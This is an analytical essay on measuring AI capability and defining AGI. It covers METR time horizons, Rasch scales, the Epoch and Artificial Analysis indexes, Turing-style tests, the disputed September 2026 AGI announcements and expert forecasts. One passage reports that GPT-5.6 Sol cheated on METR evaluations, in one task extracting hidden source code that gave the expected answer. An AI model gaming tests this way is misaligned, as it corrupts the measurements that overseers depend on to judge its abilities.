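Human failures also affect what counts as human level. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares models with the people METR timed, which is fairer than requiring perfect success. If half of the skilled people fail at eight-hour tasks, their 50 percent horizon is eight hours. A system with the same horizon has equalled them, even though it fails half of those tasks.

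### Too few long tasks

The best systems now succeed at most of the tasks in METR's original set, which makes their horizons hard to measure. In January METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and was using estimates for the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. She wrote that she did not take the specific number literally. By May METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

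Because there are so few long tasks, small decisions in the analysis have large effects. In March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. METR (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and older models' horizons by less.

Cheating causes a similar problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts, because counting them as successes lengthens the horizon and counting them as failures shortens it.

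The November update added much longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates. Estimates are hard to avoid because timing four people on a month-long task takes four months of skilled work, and some of the four will probably fail.

### Horizons in other kinds of work

A horizon measured on software tasks doesn't apply to other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons in areas such as self-driving and operating a computer also grew exponentially, but their lengths were very different. METR expects a single system's horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

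A model's measured time horizon also depends on the test conditions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model on a different set of tasks without letting it write out its reasoning. The model's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, but it solved so many tasks that the true figure could be from eight minutes to an hour.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they come with complete instructions and a program can check the result. METR found that the systems it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests. For the November update, it tried some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed AI tests for METR's own research, and its staff found none of the tests good enough to use. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar", whereas a year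 earlier every model had been clearly below it.

### What a longer horizon measures

Human working time measures how hard a task is for people, and it is useful for measuring machines only where tasks that are harder for people are also harder for machines. Solving 30 linear equations in 30 unknowns by hand takes about 9,000 multiplications, or 75 hours of work at 30 seconds each. An old desktop computer can do it in seconds, so on tasks like this one it would have a time horizon of about two working weeks. METR avoids some such cases by not counting a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, but that rule would not exclude this one, because most of its steps depend on earlier ones.

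On METR's software tasks, human time predicts machine difficulty well overall. But when Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship, instead of assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, they found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

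They also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's chart almost exactly, and more closely than the corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability at software tasks, but with somewhat misleading labels on its axis.

The time horizon ranks systems on METR's tasks, except where the confidence intervals are too wide to separate them. Above 30 minutes, its logarithm is roughly an interval scale of software ability. Hours form a ratio scale, so a 40-hour horizon is ten times as long as a 4-hour one, but that ratio describes the tasks and doesn't mean the system with the longer horizon is ten times as able.

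A time horizon of a week, or even a year, does not amount to human equivalence either. A system can reach it while failing half the tasks of that length, and the tasks cover only a few kinds of work. A person who joins a firm also learns about its customers, its past mistakes and whom to ask, and after a year can do things that no newcomer could do in any number of hours.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

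A difficulty scale can be built without timing people. Item response theory, which educational testers developed, estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of the people answering them from the same set of results. Each estimate depends on the other, because a question counts as hard if able people tend to miss it, and people count as able if they tend to answer hard questions correctly. A computer can still estimate both together by searching for the difficulties and abilities that best predict who answered which questions correctly.

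In the simplest version, the Rasch model, only the gap between ability a and difficulty d matters:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − d

The table shows the chance of success for two invented systems.

| | Easy task (d = −1) | Hard task (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| System A (a = 0) | 73% | 27% |
| System B (a = 1) | 88% | 50% |

System B's ability is one point higher than A's, so its odds of success on either task are about 2.7 times as good. The scale's zero is arbitrary, because adding 100 to every ability and difficulty leaves each gap unchanged. The size of a point is also arbitrary, because we could multiply every ability and difficulty by ten, divide the gap by ten in the formula, and get the same predictions. Ratios between such scores therefore mean no more than ratios between IQ scores.

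The Rasch model looks like an interval scale, since one point always changes the odds by the same factor. However, we can write it in another form. If A and D are the numbers whose natural logarithms are a and d, the formula becomes

p = A ÷ (A + D)

System A now has an ability of 1 and system B has 2.7. The new scale has a true zero, where a system never succeeds at anything, so B has 2.7 times A's ability on this scale. Both forms make identical predictions, so no test result could favour one over the other. The ratio meaningfully compares odds, but calling it a ratio of intelligence is a choice about what to name it.

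Both forms assume that one number is enough to describe a system. If system A is better at mathematics and system B is better at programming, giving each system a single ability score cannot predict both results.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses a method of this kind to combine many benchmarks into one number. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. In Epoch's separate indexes for particular fields, GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. The overall ranking therefore depends on how many benchmarks of each kind go into the index.

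When Epoch launched the index in 2025, it fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. If it had given them 0 and 100 instead, the newer models GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored 180, 170 and 160. GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 2.5 percent on the published scale and by 12.5 percent on the other. On both scales, its lead in points over GPT-5.6 Sol is twice its lead over Claude Fable 5.1.

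Comparisons of speed rely on this property. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its main finding as progress at roughly twice the earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and refers to gains on the Epoch index. Neither the arbitrary zero nor the size of a point affects such a comparison.

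The equal spacing of the points does matter when comparing rates of progress. Suppose a developer's models have abilities of 0, 1 and 3 in successive years on the Rasch scale. The gain in the second year is twice the gain in the first. In the other form of the Rasch model, the same abilities are 1, 2.7 and 20.1, and the second gain is about ten times the first. "Twice as fast" is a reasonable description under the usual convention that equal proportional changes in the odds count as equal progress, but the tests alone can't establish that progress doubled.

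The Epoch index therefore ranks systems and, given its assumptions, measures intervals between them, but it doesn't support ratios. It also has no point marked as human level, because nobody has given all the benchmarks to a sample of people. The two models at the top of the index in late 2026 still fell short of Epoch's employee standard in Hong's tests.

### Demand scales

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, a paper from the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo's group, describes a method called ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels") that rates each task's difficulty on 18 scales instead of one. The scales cover demands such as kinds of reasoning and knowledge. A language model rates each question on every scale by comparing it with written descriptions of the levels, which run from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. For example, "What is the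 capital of France?" might get a 1 for knowledge and a 0 for logical reasoning.

A system's ability on a scale is the level at which its chance of success falls to one half, the same rule METR uses for time. Because the ratings describe each question rather than the test it came from, they can help predict whether a system will succeed at a question from a new test, and they can show why it failed, neither of which is possible with an overall score of 60 percent.

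The group proposes these as ratio scales. The zero is convincing, since some questions require no logical reasoning, but a ratio scale also needs equal steps. Written descriptions of levels only establish an order, so the group would need separate evidence that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5. Until then, it is safer to treat the levels as ranks. Combining the 18 abilities into one number for a system also requires choosing weights, a choice that affects percentage scores for AGI too.

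### What anchoring to human results adds

A score of 166 means little to most people, but they can easily understand "about a week of skilled work". Nguyen and Fithian call converting scores into familiar units "capability anchoring". Researchers estimate abilities and difficulties from test results, work out how difficulty relates to a familiar unit such as human working time, and then express each ability in that unit. The Lexile system does something similar for reading by placing readers and books on one scale.

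Human results could also define the steps on a demand scale. A task could be at level 1 if one adult in ten can do it, level 2 if one in a hundred can, and so on. Each step would be a tenfold drop in the number of people who succeed. But the scale would stop just short of level 10, because there are fewer than ten billion people. Human working time has a similar limit, since nobody can time people on a task that no person can finish. Universal intelligence has no such limit, but nobody can calculate it.

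An anchor also adds a conversion that may fail outside the range where researchers checked it. METR's earlier tasks took people at most about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same line. Some commentators nevertheless convert new models' Epoch scores into METR hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared the converted figures with data on tasks that OpenAI and Google staff give to AI systems. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizon on real work at OpenAI was about 16 minutes, while the converted figure was roughly nine hours, or 33 times as long. At Google, the horizon was about nine minutes and the converted figure was roughly six hours, or 41 times as long.

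Some of that gap must come from the tasks, because everyday work at a company is messier than METR's tests and staff may hand over their more awkward problems. The comparison shows that an employer can learn little about hour-long tasks of one kind from results on hour-long tasks of another, though it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

### An index whose tests change

Artificial Analysis takes a simpler approach and averages test scores. Version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index, described in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The table shows how many more questions or tasks a model must get right on some of the tests to gain one index point.

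| Test | Questions or tasks | Weight | Extra successes for one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 15% | about 5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 10% | about 7 |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| AA-Omniscience (accuracy) | 3,000 | 10% | 300 |

A point can therefore represent five scientific computing tasks or 300 factual questions. Another 15 percent of the index comes from a test that compares models' work in pairs. Like chess ratings, the resulting ratings depend on a model's opponents as well as its own work.

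The points also change meaning when the company replaces a test. Its list of retired tests includes MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and earlier versions of several tests now in the index. For one physics test, CritPt v2, the index uses only the 40 hardest of the 70 problems. Suppose a model solves all 30 easier problems and 20 of the hard ones. It scores 71 percent on the full test and 50 percent on the hard part. With a weight of 10 percent, switching from the full test to the hard part lowers the model's index score by about two points, although the model is the same.

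Replacing tests is sensible, because a test that every leading model passes no longer distinguishes between them. But a model that scored 60 on an old version of the index may be weaker than one that scores 45 on the new version, so comparing them requires running both on the same version. Testing one model on both versions isn't enough to convert other models' scores, because one model might lose ten points in the change and another 25, depending on how much each relied on the easier tests.

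Within a single version, the index ranks models by its chosen tests and weights. The work a point represents varies from test to test, so the index doesn't measure intervals. It doesn't support ratios either.

The Epoch index handles new tests better, because results from models that took both old and new tests connect them on a single scale. That connection weakens as progress speeds up. If new models get full marks on the old tests and old models score zero on the new ones, few results are left to show how far apart the tests are on the scale.

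## Recognising general intelligence without a definition

Anyone who uses a score to declare a machine generally intelligent must first decide which score is high enough. Some people think they can skip this step because they expect to recognise such a machine when they see one.

The phrase "I know it when I see it" comes from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in *Jacobellis v. Ohio*, a 1964 obscenity case. The US Supreme Court overturned Ohio's conviction of Nico Jacobellis, a cinema manager, for showing Louis Malle's film *Les Amants*. Stewart thought the state could ban only hard-core pornography. He wrote that he might never succeed in defining it, but that he could recognise it and this film did not qualify.

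Stewart's method settled the case because he had a vote. The justices divided six to three, and Ohio had to accept the result. But other cinema managers could not tell from his remark which films were legal. For several years the justices watched disputed films and voted on them one by one, until *Miller v. California* (1973) set out a three-part test. Part of that test depends on how "the average person" would see the work, so the court also came to rely on a reference group.

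The economist Tyler Cowen applied Stewart's phrase to AI in April 2025, when OpenAI released its model o3. In his Marginal Revolution post *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), he advised readers to put many questions to the model and then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. Cowen himself judged that he had now seen AGI.

Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy*, called this argument "half-assed". The business professor Ethan Mollick, whom Willison (2025) quotes, didn't know whether o3 was AGI, but thought people could credibly call it "Jagged AGI", since it was superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* granted that Cowen's view wasn't crazy, but attributed this more to the term AGI than to o3.

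Cowen's question is fair, but the answer depends on what one expected. Someone who had expected little would recognise AGI years before someone who had expected a lot, even if they agreed about everything the model could do. Questioning a model also covers only what shows up in conversation. It would not reveal o3's time horizon, which METR put at under two hours.

### The Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think, which he thought was too vague to discuss, with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to pass as the person, and then says which is which. The game needs no definition of intelligence, but its rules specify who judges, for how long, and whom the machine competes against. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being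 right after five minutes.

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran this three-way version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Nearly 300 people, some students and some recruited online, played about a thousand games. In each game, the judge chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes. The researchers told some of the programs to pose as a rather introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture.

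| Program | Judges took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with the persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 21% |

A perfect imitation would score 50 percent, because the judges could only guess. GPT-4.5 scored 73 percent, so the judges could evidently tell the two apart but drew the wrong conclusion, because GPT-4.5 matched their idea of a person better than the actual person did. Even without the persona, GPT-4.5 met the standard in Turing's prediction, because the judges were right only 64 percent of the time.

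GPT-4.5 had the same abilities in both conditions, so the 37-point gap between its two scores reflects how well it played a part. ELIZA, which mostly turns the user's statements into questions, did about as well as GPT-4o, a far more capable program. The judges' methods help explain this, because they were sensible ways to identify the human but poor ways to measure intelligence. In about 60 percent of games the judges made small talk about things like the other party's day, and in about half they asked about feelings, opinions or humour. They tested knowledge and reasoning less often, and usually explained their verdicts by the style of the writing or the flow of the conversation.

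### A test lasting several days

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes a version of the Turing test in which the judge assesses work instead of conversation. He notes that programs in the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition, fooled judges partly by imitating typing errors. In his Turing-AGI Test, the candidate is either a program or a skilled professional, and gets a computer with a web browser and video-call software. The judge designs several days of work that the candidate doesn't know about in advance. It might begin with training as a call-centre operator and continue with real calls and regular feedback. The program passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

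Developers can't tune a model to questions that a judge has yet to invent, which is an advantage over a fixed benchmark. A test lasting several days would also expose weaknesses in memory and learning on the job that a five-minute chat would miss. Ng would be content if every system failed, because he thinks businesses have set a low bar for AGI and misled students choosing a subject and executives choosing investments.

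But Ng does not say how many kinds of work a program must do. If the judge sets only call-centre work, a program built for call centres could pass. A system that can do four in five of the jobs judges might pick has an 80 percent chance of passing a test with one job, but about an 11 percent chance of passing one that requires success at ten unrelated jobs (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Because judges can choose which jobs to set and how many, it is hard to compare one pass with another. Ng also requires the program to work as well as a skilled professional, so his test is closer to an ordinary comparison with people than to Stewart's method.

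### Useful from far away

The best argument for leaving AGI undefined is that people can work towards a goal they have only vaguely described. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares it to driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. If a driver leaving Chicago says "the Bay Area", everyone knows which way to go. Whether the destination is San Francisco or Oakland matters only near the end of the drive.

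Toner makes a similar argument when she calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas rather than a single point. People use other fuzzy concepts, such as love and justice, without much trouble. When researchers began to talk about AGI in the early 2000s, AI programs each did one thing, such as filtering spam or spotting card fraud. They were so far from every version of AGI that the differences between the versions hardly mattered, and the term pointed in a clear direction.

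Toner thinks the term "AGI" stopped being useful once AI systems had passed some people's definitions of it but were still well short of others'. She dates this to as early as 2022, because the first ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but far below human level at most things. Now one speaker may use the term to mean o3 with a few tools, another an AI that could run civilisation without people, and a third a conscious machine that works exactly as a brain does.

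People who disagree about AGI often disagree about which changes would count as getting closer to it, so the problem is more than vagueness. "Bald" is vague too, but two people who disagree about whether a man with thinning hair is bald still agree that losing more of it would make him balder. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", because a model that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, said that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading. A model that became much better at mathematics by training on even more text would be no closer to the system Bach describes.

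Toner suggests "superintelligence" for anyone who still needs a word for AI far beyond today's. She admits that it is just as fuzzy and recommends it only because it is further away, so by her own argument it will also become less useful as AI gets closer to it.

### Standards that move

People also have a history of withdrawing recognition. The computer scientist Larry Tesler said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Musser writes that after each advance, such as the victories at chess and Go, the field redrew the boundary of intelligence to exclude machines.

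Critics were sometimes right to drop a test after a machine passed it. A person who plays chess like Kasparov is usually good at other difficult things, so people took chess skill as a sign of wider ability. Deep Blue showed that it does not indicate this in a machine, which was a good reason to drop the test. It is different if a critic names a standard, a machine meets it, and the critic adds another without giving a reason. An outsider can often tell these cases apart only if the critic wrote down the standard and the reason for it beforehand.

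In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, for example, the interviewer remarked that AI had learned to talk like a human long ago, then immediately suggested that the real mark of AGI was continuing to learn, because a system that remembers is far more useful. Brockman replied that whether a model stores memories in its internal settings or in a file of notes was a detail, as long as it learns and adapts as people would expect "a real AI" to. Hendrycks and colleagues would disagree, since they gave GPT-5 no points for storing memories.

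Moravec expected engineers to be the last to recognise a mind in a machine, because they see its mechanism. He thought Deep Blue's engineers also didn't understand chess well enough to see what had impressed Kasparov about its play.

In September 2026, by contrast, the president of the company that built GPT-6 Astra and the head of the company that supplied its chips were among the first to announce AGI, and many of the doubters were outsiders. One likely reason is that both men had something to sell. But Moravec's explanation also assumed that engineers would understand their machines. Deep Blue's engineers had written its rules, while the developers of a large neural network train it, see much less of its mechanism, and can't fully explain how it reaches an answer.

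### September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Shortly before, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an extremely vaguely defined term, according to Huxiu's *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026). Greg Brockman ended his remarks at the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether this model met the definition (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Constantin took him to mean that the model did meet the definition (*OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026).

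Brockman's other remarks explain why reporters could differ. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In the Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch, he said that Astra, the model before it or the one after it would cross most people's threshold. He was predicting what other people would recognise, and he could be right even if no one knows which model crossed it first.

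OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* pointed out that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of such work. Artificial Analysis ran its own version of the test and rated GPT-6 Astra below its predecessor.

Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He credited GPT-6 Astra and promised 400,000 more chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

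Huang gave no definition of AGI. In March, he had defined it on a podcast as the ability to create a billion-dollar company and declared that it had been achieved, as Roytburg (2026) recalls in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. If he was right then, a model released in September can't have brought AGI about. If the March definition still applied, his claim needed an example of such a company, but the analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that such a business was still hypothetical.

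The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, a small version of Ng's test. The model finished the job, but Halperin had to supervise it for three hours. He had tested the older model, so his experience is only weak evidence about Astra.

ARC Prize declined to claim that AGI had been achieved, though it had better evidence for the claim than anyone: GPT-6 Astra had almost solved its games using OpenAI's own memory features. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which life outside them often lacks. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the AI researcher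 Toby Walsh likewise said that the games measure one part of AGI, and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

### The tests GPT-6 Astra took and the ones it didn't

On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, published a more systematic reply, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It notes that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a threshold, so it assesses the model against tests that researchers have proposed. The table includes several of these tests and adds results published elsewhere.

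| Test | What the machine must do | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | pass for a person in conversation | evidence from earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace test | create something its designers can't account for | evidence from earlier GPT models only |
| Coffee test | make coffee in an unfamiliar house | no reported attempt |
| Robot student test | enrol at a university and earn a degree | no reported attempt |
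| Nilsson's employment test | do ordinary human jobs | not tried on whole jobs; met about 65% of requirements on Epoch AI's office tasks |
| ARC-AGI-3 | learn unfamiliar games efficiently | 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features, 62.7% without |
| METR's time horizon | no pass mark | about a working week |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | complete at least eight of ten | no reported attempt at the full set |

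GPT-6 Astra most clearly passes ARC-AGI-3, though the test's makers say that passing it doesn't prove AGI. It falls short most clearly on office work. It would probably fail the coffee and student tests today, because they need a robot and it still has trouble controlling simulated hands.

The Lovelace test is less useful now than when Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues proposed it in 2001. At that time, a program that surprised its own designers would have been remarkable. Developers now can't explain in detail why a neural network writes most of its sentences, so on a loose reading of the test almost any chatbot passes.

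Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, prefers the last test in the table, which he drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They say that a system that can do at least eight of its ten tasks would give strong evidence of generality. Astra looks close on some of them. One is mastering a new video game within hours, which is much like ARC-AGI-3. Another is turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, which OpenAI used Astra to do for its Navier–Stokes proof.

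Other tasks on the list set a strange standard for human-level intelligence. One is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could do. The only way to tell whether a screenplay is "Oscar-calibre" is also to have people read it and say so. The list was meant to replace vague claims with definite tasks, but some of its tasks still have to be judged by Stewart's method.

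OpenAI's own results, which the AGI Society also reports, are uneven. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows. The AGI Society also cautions that a stronger internal model found the Navier–Stokes proof, which appeared within days of the two announcements, and that Astra formalised and verified it. Anyone who credits Astra with the discovery is judging several systems as if they were one, much as Moravec did with his metaphor of rising water.

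Later verdicts differed. Goertzel told Musser that Astra worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. The consultancy Forrester applied criteria it had published in August 2025 and concluded that AGI had arrived. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, it accused critics such as Marcus of shifting the standard for AGI towards superintelligence.

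Forrester deserves credit for writing its standard down a year in advance. It defines AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. Forrester itself says that Astra's learning "dies with the run" and that its collaboration is weak. Astra still passes because Forrester's first stage of AGI only requires a system to work within a specific domain under close supervision. That is hard to reconcile with the word "general", and most people would call such a system narrow.

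### Criteria for judging the claims

Three months before the September dispute, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) proposed a procedure for judging claims that AGI has arrived. The procedure scores existing definitions, without adding a new one, on five ordinal scales for how well they could settle a public claim. A separate audit then covers who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who checks it from outside and who may change it.

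The procedure is meant to expose the choices that a definition leaves open, such as which people and tasks it covers. Aguilera Briones tried it on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance, and failed under those based on levels of ability, psychological tests or learning efficiency. Under economic definitions, it could not be settled without evidence that AI was replacing workers. People who reject the term altogether declined to judge the claim.

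The September claims can't be scored because neither Brockman nor Huang offered a definition to score. The audit can still be applied to them and to the other verdicts.

| Verdict on GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Stake in the answer | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman: "the AGI era" | none stated | sells the model | nobody, with no standard to check |
| Huang: "AGI has arrived" | none stated; a different one in March | sells the chips | nobody, with no standard to check |
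| ARC Prize: no claim of AGI | its own, published before the test | makes the tests, including the next one | ARC Prize |
| Forrester: "barely competent" AGI | its own, published in August 2025 | sells advice about AI | Forrester |

An answer can be right even if whoever gives it has an interest in it. ARC Prize also has an interest, since a foundation that builds tests for the gap between AI and AGI would have less to do if the gap closed. But ARC Prize and Forrester gave readers something to check, and readers can criticise Forrester's verdict because its criteria are public.

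If we supply the missing definitions ourselves, Astra changes less than the announcements suggested. The claim still succeeds under a definition based on task performance, because "many tasks" was always an easy standard to meet. The ARC-AGI-3 result makes the claim much stronger under a definition based on learning efficiency, but only with OpenAI's memory features and without counting the model's training. If the definition uses levels of ability, the answer still depends on how many tasks count as "most". Judging Astra by a psychological profile would require a fresh set of tests, including tests of long-term memory. Whether it meets an economic definition remains open for the same reason as before.

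Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, and says that other people must repeat the exercise before anyone can call the method validated. Stewart's judgement counted because he sat on a court with the power to decide. The method has no such authority behind it, and no company has to submit a claim to it. Even so, its first requirement, that people say which definition they are using, is easy to meet. If Brockman had said on 3 September that he was using the definition in OpenAI's charter, the reporters in the room could have asked him for the GDPval score.

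## How the definition changes forecasts, contracts and reported progress

Forecasters need a definition of AGI to know when a prediction has come true. Companies need one if they agree to make payments until AGI arrives, as OpenAI and Microsoft once did. By September 2026 nothing depended on how Brockman defined AGI, so he could welcome reporters to the AGI era without defining it.

### Every task or every occupation

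A survey that AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023 shows how much wording alone can change a forecast. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. They asked some of them when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, which they called full automation of labour.

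Both groups had to judge what would be feasible, whether or not employers adopted it, and to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. The table shows the year by which each group estimated an even chance, along with results from two earlier surveys in the series. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first of those two surveys.

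| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023 the forecast date for full automation of labour was 69 years later than the date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation should come first or at the same time, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too. For comparison, the date for tasks moved by only 13 years in the 14 months between the last two surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

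Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. They had asked only the tasks group to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the occupations group may have allowed for wars or bans. That can't explain much of the gap. The occupations group put the chance at 10 percent by 2037 and 50 percent by 2116. A smooth curve through those points gives about 16 percent by 2047, the year by which the tasks group put it at 50 percent. For disruption alone to lower the figure from 50 to 16 percent, respondents would have had to expect about a two-in-three chance of it within 24 years.

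When the researchers asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91 answers) and science (77). This is evidence against another possible explanation, that people picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. If they did, they should expect manual jobs to be automated last.

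The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for all occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be especially hard to automate. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon may be less likely to believe that machines will soon do every job. The survey can't confirm this, because everyone in the occupations group answered the questions in that order.

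Some respondents may also have taken "every task" to mean a list of separate tasks, each done by its own machine, like the machines that together make up Moravec's flood. An occupation needs one system that can combine the tasks, so on that reading a later date for occupations is reasonable, although 69 years is a long gap if machines can already do every task separately.

Even with the same definition, forecasts varied with the form of the question. Researchers asked to give a year for each probability put the even-chance date for tasks 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for each year put it 34 years away.

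Forecast dates also depend on the threshold chosen. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of the tasks that humans are paid to do could be automated by AI. The median answers were 21.5 percent already, with an even chance of 90 percent in 25 years and 99 percent in 50. Someone who defines AGI as doing 90 percent of paid tasks and someone who requires 99 percent could therefore agree about everything else and still give dates 25 years apart.

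The predictions in these surveys are out of date. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, but it took three years.

### Two questions on Metaculus

Forecasting sites try to avoid such confusion by specifying in advance exactly what would count as general AI. Metaculus has two long-running questions on it. The easier one is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), and the harder one drops the word "weakly". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the rules of the harder one. Each question requires a single unified system that can do every task on its list.

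| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | a Turing test at the level of the Loebner Prize's silver medal | a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges who try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | common-sense questions about what a pronoun refers to, and the mathematics part of a US college entrance exam | exam questions across many subjects, and programming problems |
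| Other skills | learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all its rooms | assemble a complex model car from written instructions |
| Forecast in October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Forecast in October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Metaculus still listed both questions as open in October 2026. Its forecasters gave ranges of September 2026 to November 2029 for the easier question and March 2028 to October 2036 for the harder one.

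The easier question is still open, even though AI systems can solve famous mathematical problems. Its rules require one system to pass all four tests. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a February post in which Ethan Mollick counted three of them as met, with only the Atari game left, but he credited the conversation test to GPT-4.5, the pronoun test to GPT-3 and the exam to GPT-4.

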